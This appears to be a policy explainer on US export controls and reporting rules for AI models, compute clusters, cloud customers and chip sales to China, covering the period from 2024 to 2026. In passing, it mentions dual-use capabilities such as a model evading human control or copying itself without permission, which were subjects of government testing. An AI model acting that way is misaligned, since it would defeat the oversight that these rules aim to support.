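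A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be changed to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. A model can meet the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

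Developers can't reliably tell before training whether a model will be that capable, so the order used the amount of computation as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second.

Unlike TPP, this measure does not multiply operations by their bit length, so a chip scores higher at lower precision. Reaching 10²⁰ takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, a common precision for training, and half as many at 8 bits. The 16-bit figure is about twice the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a whole middle-tier country buy on ordinary licences over three years. A cluster at the threshold, running at its peak rate, would perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for models,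 in a million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days. Real training runs take longer, but the owner of a reportable cluster could still train a reportable model within weeks.

The Defense Production Act allows the President to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS had already used this power to survey defence-related industries, usually about employment, finances, production and supply chains. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop advanced AI models, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Act prohibits officials from publishing the answers unless the President determines that withholding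 them is contrary to the national defence. This survey appears to be the only collection BIS carried out under the order's reporting provisions.

### September 2024: quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners

In September 2024 BIS proposed to follow the survey with regular reports. The duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States, so it could have covered universities as well as companies. BIS also proposed a different definition of a cluster. The order had counted machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre condition.

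Each quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July or October, a covered person would have emailed BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the answers were due within 30 days. If an answer was incomplete, the respondent had 14 days to correct it, and BIS could also ask for clarifications within seven. The questions had to cover four topics:

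- current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, and the physical and cyber protections for the training process
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce the risks or strengthen security
- other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on activities or risks that raised national security concerns

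None of the proposal's four topics expressly mentions the location or total computing power of a cluster, although the order required owners to report both. BIS could still have asked about them, because the proposal allowed questions on other matters. But owners could learn much more from the proposed text about the coming questions on models than about those on hardware.

A company with nothing new to report could have said so in a short message, but it would have had to send one in each of the seven quarters after its last notification of a training run or cluster. A developer that notified BIS of one large run in April 2025 and then had nothing new to report would have had to keep confirming this until January 2027.

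BIS justified the reports as a way to learn what the defence industry could rely on. Officials needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military products, and whether attackers could disable or steal them. BIS also wanted the results of tests on dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to produce biological weapons or could copy itself without permission. It argued that these results would help the government prepare for enemies who used such models. The number of capable companies is clearly relevant to industrial supply, but the test results are less directly related to it, and the reports would have worked as a safety disclosure system as well as a survey of suppliers. BIS promoted the proposal partly by saying it would help ensure high standards of safety and reliability.

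BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. BIS described the information as extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store it, which suggests that the agency had not decided how to keep it secure.

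*Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, recommended going further than the proposed rule. It called for wider quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. The proposed rule covered only clusters above a very high threshold, whereas a registry might need to track chips before they became part of one.

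### January 2024: identifying cloud customers

BIS had published its proposal on cloud providers eight months earlier, on 29 January 2024. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had already argued that applying identity checks like those banks make to the sale of computing time could warn the government of sudden advances in AI capabilities and close loopholes in the export controls.

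But most of the BIS proposal came from an earlier, different concern. The software industry association BSA (2024) noted in its comments that the proposal implemented two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers for attacks and move to new ones before investigators catch up. The second, order 14110, added the duty to report large AI training runs and extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

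The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), in which a customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs its own choice of software on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) includes free trials, proxy services and networks that speed up the delivery of web pages in the definition. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. It reached the upper figure by assuming that every American telecommunications reseller also resold cloud services, which it thought unlikely.

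Each provider would have had to write and run a customer identification programme. Its staff first had to establish whether a customer was a US person. If so, and if all its beneficial owners were too, the remaining duties fell away. A beneficial owner was anyone who controlled the customer to a substantial degree or owned at least 25 per cent of it. For foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider had to obtain:

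- the full legal name, or all the names a business used
- the address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- for a company, its country of registration and its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a credit card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone details
- the IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each use

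The provider could verify identities with documents or in other ways, as long as it could form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would have to keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used, protect them and restrict employees' access to them. BIS decided not to require national identity numbers after commenters persuaded it that this would be unduly burdensome.

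Providers would not have routinely sent any of these records to the government. Once a year, each provider would have certified that it had reviewed its identification programme, updated it for new services and threats, and kept count of the customers it could not verify. On the certification form, it would also have given its number of customers, a description of its foreign markets, a list of its foreign resellers, and the tools it used to detect malicious activity and large training runs. BIS would have been able to inspect the written programme on ten days' notice, assess compliance and request an audit.

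A provider that knew of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model covered by the rule would have had 15 days to report it. "Knowledge" was defined as broadly as in the EAR. The duty would also have applied when an ordinary project grew into a covered one, and when an American firm paid for its stake in a foreign company partly with cloud credits that it had reason to believe would go towards training such a model. Foreign resellers would have had to report to their American supplier, which would have had to pass the report on to the department.

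BIS defined covered models by their potential use in cyberattacks and related activity, including disinformation. It did not say how large a covered model had to be, but promised to publish technical conditions later, which could include the amount of computation used in training.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification programme if it ran an approved scheme against abuse. Joining an industry consortium and cooperating voluntarily with law enforcement would count in its favour. The exemption did not cover reports on training runs. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

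### An imagined start-up in Lisbon

Suppose a Portuguese start-up rents servers from an American cloud company to build software for lawyers. Its founder owns 55 per cent, a Finnish investor owns 30 per cent and the employees share the rest. The provider therefore has to identify the company, the founder and the investor. In its first year the start-up uses a few dozen chips and attracts little attention. In its second year it raises a lot of money and signs a contract to train a model large enough to exceed whatever threshold BIS has set.

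| Information | Held by the provider | Annual certification | Training report, within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's name, address and country of registration | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names of the founder and the investor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payment card or account number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Email addresses and telephone numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| IP address, date and time of each log-in | Yes | No | Yes |
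| Copy or description of identity documents | Yes | No | Only if BIS asked |
| Estimated computation, dates and type of chip | No set duty | No | Yes |
| Security of the model weights, and past breaches | No set duty | No | Yes |

In the first year, the start-up would have been one of the customers counted in the certification. If the provider had failed to verify its identity, the form would also have described the account and given the date the provider planned to close it. In the second year, BIS would have received most of the file, including when the start-up's engineers had logged in and from which internet connections. The report would also have covered any theft of model weights or similar security incident in the past four years, and BIS could have asked further questions about national security risks.

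If the start-up closed its account in June 2026, the provider would have had to keep the file until June 2028, even if the start-up had never trained a large model.

The outcome might have been different if the start-up had signed its contract with a European subsidiary of the American company. BIS did not count foreign subsidiaries as US providers, in response to commenters who thought that including them would exceed the 2021 order. A subsidiary that resold its parent's services might still have fallen under the rules for foreign resellers, so the outcome would have depended largely on how the group arranged its contracts.

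### The Stored Communications Act

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers from abusing American infrastructure. But CDT (2024) argued that the reports on training runs would force providers to break the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect customer information held by communications and computing companies. The Act covers, among others, firms that offer computer storage or processing to the public over an electronic communications system. BIS defines IaaS very similarly, so most cloud providers would probably fall under both definitions.

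A company that the Act covers generally may not give the government a customer's name, address or payment details unless officials first obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant. CDT thought the IP address records might require a court order, not just a subpoena. The Act has exceptions, such as when the customer consents or someone faces imminent death or serious injury, but CDT concluded that these did not apply to routine reports on AI training.

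Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that the President's emergency powers do not override the Act. Richard Salgado had run law enforcement and information security matters at Google, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They pointed out that no regulation or executive order can override a statute, so BIS would need to rely on IEEPA, a general law from the 1970s. Courts normally read a general law as giving way to a later, more specific one. Congress could have included an exception for declared emergencies in the 1986 Act but did not.

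This seems a strong argument on the wording of the laws, and BIS did not answer it in the proposal. Salgado and Litt allowed that the department might have an explanation it had not published. One possibility was to require customers to consent to the reports when they opened an account, but it is unclear whether consent counts if a regulation makes it a condition of getting the service. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* also described a direct conflict between the proposal and the Act, and CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) asked the government to clarify how the two fitted together.

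CDT objected only to disclosure and accepted that a rule requiring providers to keep the same records would not violate the Act. Officials could still obtain the records with a subpoena in a criminal investigation, or with a national security letter (a written demand in counter-terrorism and counter-intelligence cases). The Act appears to prevent a standing rule that sends a customer's details to BIS before anyone has a reason to investigate that customer. CDT therefore asked the department to drop the training reports, limit them to companies outside the Act, or explain in detail how the reports complied with the Act.

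CDT also objected that the category of covered models was too broad. Many models can already write code or persuasive text, so almost any large one has capabilities that "could" help with a cyberattack or disinformation. BIS could have answered this objection by publishing a high computation threshold, since coverage under the proposal depended on technical conditions that BIS would set. But BIS had not published those conditions, so commenters could not judge whether the rule would affect a few foreign customers or thousands.

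### Keeping the records

CDT was concerned that the duty to keep records would harm privacy. Americans might have to show a passport or green card to prove that they were US persons, because foreign visitors can also hold a driving licence. Providers would be under pressure to keep copies in case of an audit. CDT worried particularly about journalists, dissidents and business people who travel abroad. It wanted BIS to specify the acceptable evidence and require providers to destroy the copies promptly after checking them.

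Foreign customers faced a larger risk because the proposal required providers to keep their details for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. CDT considered this disproportionate because it covered every foreign customer, and very few of them would be hackers. The requirement also went against data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs and delete the data once it no longer needs them. A provider with a large store of names, card numbers and log-in times would be an attractive target for the kind of attack the proposal was meant to prevent.

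The proposal also conflicted with European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using, so the provider in the Lisbon example could have had an American duty to keep the founder's details and a European duty to erase them. CDT warned that foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States, some of them less secure. CCIA and the other associations raised a related concern about the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, an arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe to American companies.

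#### The government's case

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted providers to keep customer records because hackers could rent a server, attack from it and abandon it quickly, and foreign resellers might never have recorded who they were. Investigators who arrived with a subpoena could then find nothing to collect. Keeping the records for two years would give investigators time to discover an attack and trace the account. BIS also believed that many providers already collected most of the required information, and it let each one design its own checks to suit its size and customers.

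BIS responded to privacy concerns that companies had raised in 2021 about the GDPR and California's privacy law. It said it had tried to make the proposal consistent with national and international obligations, because either the law did not protect the information or an exemption covered the need to collect it. BIS did not specify which data or exemptions it meant. This is a thin answer to the European objection, and it does not mention the Stored Communications Act. BIS also proposed restrictions on access to the records, with encryption as one option, and asked whether providers should have to delete the data of customers who turned out to be Americans.

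Some commenters doubted that the checks would work at all, since capable hackers can use false or stolen identities. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the government's goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected the proposed solutions to be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considered customer identification an important step despite its limits, but advised BIS to delay the reports on AI training until allies had adopted matching rules. Otherwise, a foreign developer could probably avoid being reported by renting from a provider in another country.

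### After January 2025

When the comment period on the cloud proposal closed, Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of the year, but none came. The quarterly reporting proposal was also still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA. President Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office.

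The revocation of order 14110 removed the instruction to collect reports on large models and clusters. In principle BIS could have continued, because its power to survey industry came from the Defense Production Act, not the order. But the proposal took most of its required questions from the order, and BIS never issued a final version. The revocation also removed the basis for the reports on foreign training runs and for the duty to make foreign resellers check their customers.

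The other half of the cloud proposal, the identity checks, had a stronger legal basis because it rested on Trump's 2021 order, which was not revoked with Biden's. The industry associations had already asked the Commerce Department to separate the identity checks from the AI reports, and the department could have finalised the checks alone. It had not done so by December 2026, although it doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn either proposal.

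The federal government has since returned to both subjects by other means. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed order 14409, which directed agencies to design a system for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says that access would last up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Participation is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) says the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) adds that companies with federal contracts may feel obliged to take part anyway. The main concern is a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Giving the government a model to test does not disclose where the developer's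 clusters are or what it plans to train next.

In November 2026, an export control rule brought back checks on cloud customers by placing know-your-customer (KYC) duties on suppliers of chips to foreign data centres. These duties target companies from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, whereas the 2024 proposal would have covered American providers' foreign customers from every country. The 2026 rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the control on exports of model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

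The federal government has not reinstated mandatory reports on domestic clusters and training runs. If the Lisbon start-up rented 100,000 chips in Iowa today, no federal rule appears to require the provider to tell BIS.

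## May 2025 to October 2026: the worldwide system is dropped and sales to China gain conditions

The second Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before most of its duties took effect. Over the next year and a half it also opened a route for some chip sales to China and let the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy AI chips without a licence. BIS nevertheless asked exporters for more information about their customers than before, partly because the newly allowed sales required evidence that buyers met the conditions.

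### May 2025: an unenforced rule and new warning signs

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads the bureau, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime. In the announcement, which appears in *News and Updates* (2026), BIS said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The repeal came in November 2026, so the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months with almost no effect.

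In practice the law went back to the October 2023 rule. A buyer in Poland could again receive H100s without a licence, a quota or a certificate. A buyer in Saudi Arabia still needed a licence, because the country is in Group D:4. Chip factories continued to file their quarterly reports.

On the same day, BIS published three pieces of guidance. One warned companies about using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, and another warned about letting American chips train Chinese AI models. The third, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gave exporters 11 new red flags to watch for and seven checks to make. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) noted that this guidance was not a regulation but could still trigger licence requirements. An exporter who sees a published red flag and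 ships anyway will find it hard to deny having had "knowledge".

Besides missing delivery addresses and data centres without adequate power or cooling, the red flags included:

- a customer that had received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or whose orders rose sharply afterwards
- a home address as the only known location, for more chips than one person could use
- little or no online presence, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of a website
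- an address shared with, or similar to, that of a party on a US government screening list
- a law office, virtual office or shipping company as the end user's premises
- a cloud provider that could not affirm that its users had their headquarters outside China

BIS chose October 2022 because the chip controls began that month, and a customer that appeared just afterwards might be buying for someone the controls had shut out. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and demand for AI chips rose sharply, so the flag also fits most AI start-ups and many new cloud companies. On its own, it is weak evidence of smuggling.

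Several red flags expressly cover domestic customers, because smugglers can buy chips as easily in the United States as abroad. There was no general reporting duty for clusters inside the country, so this advice was one of the few things that prompted sellers to investigate American buyers too.

#### Data centres above 10 megawatts

BIS advised suppliers to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user was authorised to operate there and that the site could run the servers. It recommended visiting the site or sending an independent auditor. It also advised extra scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, because they could rent large amounts of compute to companies from restricted countries.

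Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power about 980 servers before any allowance for cooling. Those servers hold roughly 7,800 chips, with a combined TPP of about 124 million. The November 2026 rule set its threshold for foreign data centres at 12 million, which is equivalent to a site of about one megawatt, a tenth of the size that concerned BIS 18 months earlier.

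BIS's advice on cloud customers went further than the licence requirement. A supplier needed a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a restricted-country company, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a shopping model for a Chinese retailer did not meet that test. Yet BIS suggested that suppliers ask cloud providers to attest that they were not letting any restricted-country company train models on the chips. It also warned that it could add foreign companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of firms and individuals, for training models that might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies had broken no rule. For a cloud company that depended on American chips, this threat probably mattered more than the limits of the licence requirement.

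### September 2025: the 50 per cent rule

The Entity List names foreign parties whose purchases need a licence, which BIS usually expects to refuse. Until September 2025, these restrictions did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS had listed them too. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50 per cent rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. The rule also covered companies owned by parties on BIS's military end-user list or by some people and firms under Treasury sanctions.

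National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that listed owners' stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company if one listed owner holds 30 per cent and another holds 20 per cent. Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed Chinese manufacturer owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Hong Kong, which owns half of a distributor in Vietnam. The manufacturer's economic share of the distributor is only 30 per cent, but the rule covers the distributor because a covered company owns half of it. Control without ownership, such as through board seats, does not count. If several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if they come from the owner with the smallest stake.

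Exporters had to find out who owned a customer, and who owned those owners, because searching for the customer's name in a government database was no longer enough. An exporter that knew a listed party held a share in the customer, but not how large a share, had to find out the size or apply for a licence (BIS called this Red Flag 29).

The rule added less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test had already covered subsidiaries of Chinese companies since October 2023. It would matter most for buyers with no single Chinese parent. For example, a Malaysian firm owned 30 per cent by one listed Chinese company and 20 per cent by another, with the rest owned locally, might pass the headquarters test but would fail the rule's ownership test.

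The rule applied for about six weeks. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States agreed at a summit in South Korea on 30 October 2025 to suspend it in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The pause began on 10 November 2025 and was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS has extended it through 10 January 2027. BIS has not repealed the rule, so the ownership test will return in January unless it acts again.

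Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that exporters' duty under Red Flag 29 continues despite the suspension. But the notice in the Federal Register (2025) paused the rule's amendments to part 732 of the EAR, where BIS keeps its red flags, so the formal duty appears to be paused as well. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of its customer should still be careful, because the goods may end up with the owner.

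BIS also stopped adding names to the Entity List. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the bureau had added no Chinese company since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. By then ownership screening and the Entity List were leverage in a trade negotiation, and exporters had to prepare for rules whose start date depended on what was agreed about rare earths.

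### January 2026: conditions for selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into law on 15 January 2026. Kessler argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. Nvidia had long said that shutting the company out of China helped its Chinese competitors.

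The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its working memory, and it often limits how fast a trained model can respond to users. The H200 has the same peak computing rate as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832, but its memory is faster, at about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set both limits just high enough to include it.

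These chips still need a licence. BIS used to presume refusal, but it now decides applications case by case, only if the exporter supplies a long list of certifications and data. The table draws on the text in the Federal Register (2026).

| Subject | What the exporter must provide | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | TPP, memory and connection bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power, and reasons for any changes since launch | Exporter, with laboratory confirmation |
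| US supply | Units shipped to US customers, and data showing that the sale will delay no US order | Exporter |
| Volume | Evidence that exports stay within 50 per cent of US shipments | Exporter |
| Military and weapons use | Confirmation that no barred user will buy the chips or use them remotely | Exporter and buyer |
| Buyer's security | A description of its KYC procedures and physical security | Chinese buyer |
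| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers linked to eight named places | Chinese buyer or another party |
| Trained models | Verification that weights will not go to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | Chinese buyer |

#### The 50 per cent cap and the supply test

Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States. BIS describes this cap in units in its introduction to the rule, but the binding text sets it in total TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP, but they could differ if an exporter counted several versions of a chip together.

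The binding text counts shipments to US customers from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If US customers have received a million H200s, China can receive up to 500,000. The US total grows slowly once American buyers move on to newer products, and the H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's latest chips. The cap therefore leaves less room for new sales as the chip ages.

The supply test is broader than the cap. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer for any of its advanced chips, and that the chips for China will not take factory capacity needed for American buyers. Exporters could find this hard to certify honestly when customers are waiting for the newest processors, though BIS gave them some room by allowing for "normal lead times".

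#### American laboratories and the 25 per cent

Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that each shipment matches the specifications in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample of each batch instead of every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it names another laboratory.

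This requirement also means that the chips, which are made in Taiwan, must go to the United States first, because case-by-case review applies only to exports from there. A presidential proclamation issued at about the same time put a 25 per cent tariff on chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, one around the H200 and the other around the MI325X, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The BIS rule doesn't mention any payment, although journalists often describe the government's quarter share as one of its conditions. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country.

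#### The buyer's customers

The most intrusive condition concerns remote users of the chips. If a Chinese buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have an ultimate parent there. Such a list might be short for a data centre in Frankfurt, but for a cloud company in Hangzhou it would include nearly every intended business customer, because almost all of them are in China. A Chinese company therefore has to tell its American supplier who its clients will be, and the supplier has to pass this on to the US government.

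The conditions on trained models are also new for this kind of sale. The exporter must verify that the buyer will not share weights trained on the chips with users not listed in the application unless BIS agrees. It must also verify that military and other barred users will not get remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide control on model weights eight months earlier, and these conditions restored a small part of it for these sales.

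BIS says it will routinely check that the certifications are accurate, using any methods it considers appropriate. It can check American shipment figures and laboratory reports at home, but it would need Chinese cooperation to inspect a server hall in China or learn who is really logging in. BIS expected the rule to add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of work a year, or 17 minutes per application. Like its estimate for the foundry rule, that probably covers little more than filling in the form.

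### Licences and sales under the January rule

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. On 14 July Kessler told Congress there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He also said the department had given Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status.

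On 19 November, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published much more detailed licensing data covering December 2025 to May 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Under the 50 per cent cap, shipping all the approved chips would require American customers to have received nearly 1.8 million. Shipping the full 3.4 million would have required 6.8 million, so the cap alone might have ruled out many of the requests.

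Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* lists some of the approvals by buyer. Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Tencent (150,000), Baidu (43,000) and the car maker BYD (4,000) were approved for all the chips they had asked for.

All four are on a Pentagon list of companies it links to the Chinese military, as critics pointed out. Tencent had been on it since January 2025, but the other three were added in June 2026, after BIS had approved their licences. The Pentagon had also briefly listed those three in February, then withdrew that version. The list mainly affects the Pentagon's own contracts and does not by itself bar exports, so the approvals did not automatically break BIS's rules. They do show that the Pentagon and BIS judged Tencent differently. The Commerce Department responded to the criticism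 by citing the extra security requirements in the January rule, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

The approval of a smaller buyer, New Matrix, raises more doubt about the checks. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation of the company, which has an address in an industrial park near Beijing. Reporters found the building empty, and the park's managers had no record of the company. Corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm that the US government had restricted in 2024, and two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front. An empty building is close to what BIS had told exporters to look for in May 2025. One case is weak evidence about the other approved companies, but it suggests that an applicant could meet the requirement to describe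 its security without anyone visiting the site.

Chinese buyers needed import licences from Beijing as well as approval from Washington, and Beijing was encouraging its companies to use domestic processors. The first deliveries under the Chinese licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance from the United States had to stay outside the mainland. He understood the allowance to be up to 100,000 chips per company, which conflicts with the later figure of 150,000 for Tencent.

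Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers every licensed product of the H200's generation, though some reports attribute all of it to the H200. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China. Nvidia has not explained why or said whether the halt is permanent.

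The number of H200s that reached Chinese users remains unclear. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If Nvidia had already booked all of those as sales, $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 a chip, far below the price of such a processor, so either it had not yet booked most of them or the count is too high. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the House records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". The records show what BIS allowed up to May, before large-scale deliveries began, so they can't be used to count the chips delivered.

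### March 2026: a draft that scaled duties with the size of the order

While BIS was processing these applications, the Commerce Department was working on the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule that it had promised in 2025. It sent a draft to other agencies in late February 2026. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis saw a document describing the plan and published an account on 5 March.

| Size of the installation | What the draft would have required or allowed |
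|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 chips or more | Possibly foreign investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

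The AI Diffusion Rule had required little more than a certificate from small buyers. Under the draft, the manufacturer would have kept monitoring the chips after the sale, and software would have prevented a buyer from combining several small purchases into one large system. Buyers would then have had little reason to split an order among front companies. The draft would also have put a university laboratory with a few hundred chips under continuing monitoring by its supplier.

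Unlike the Biden rule, which had largely exempted close allies, the draft did not exempt them, and it did not cover model weights. Saif Khan, a former national security official under Biden, told Reuters that such a rule could help against smuggling and make building the largest clusters more secure. He objected that worldwide licences were too broad and suggested that the administration wanted them as leverage over allies. The investment terms support his suspicion, since a foreign company's spending on data centres in the United States does not show where its own chips go. The Commerce Department denied that the plan resembled Biden's "burdensome" framework and said it was discussing how to formalise the approach in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Saudi Arabia had already had to give government assurances to buy advanced chips.

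On 13 March the department withdrew the draft, according to a government website that gave no reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). An official told Bloomberg Government that the discussions had been preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). BIS never published the draft for comment, and none of its terms became binding. The draft is still useful evidence of what officials were willing to consider in an administration that had rejected Biden's system.

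### May 2026: Chinese subsidiaries abroad

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to a company from a restricted country wherever it operates. The requirement dated from October 2023, so the guidance gave exporters no new formal duty. But after it, a distributor in Kuala Lumpur would struggle to claim to have mistaken a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary for a Malaysian customer.

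Combined with the January rule, the guidance oddly puts a Chinese internet company's application for H200s under stricter review if the chips are for its data centre abroad than if they are for one in China. BIS considers an application for a data centre in Shanghai case by case, but presumes that it will refuse one for a data centre in Malaysia. BIS did not explain this difference in the January rule. One possible reason is that the laboratory tests, the tariff and the customer lists all apply to shipments from the United States to China, and BIS had no similar conditions for a Chinese company's sites elsewhere.

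The guidance concerned chips that a company would receive. If the company instead rented chips from a Malaysian-owned data centre, the main limit was still the May 2025 warning about military and weapons uses.

### July 2026: the United Arab Emirates

The UAE had been subject to the licence requirement for AI chips since 2023 as a member of Country Group D:4. On 10 July 2026 BIS announced that it would move the country from that group to A:5, a group of close partners. It cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its support for an American military operation, and its commitment to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology. Members of A:5 can receive many military and industrial goods without individual licences.

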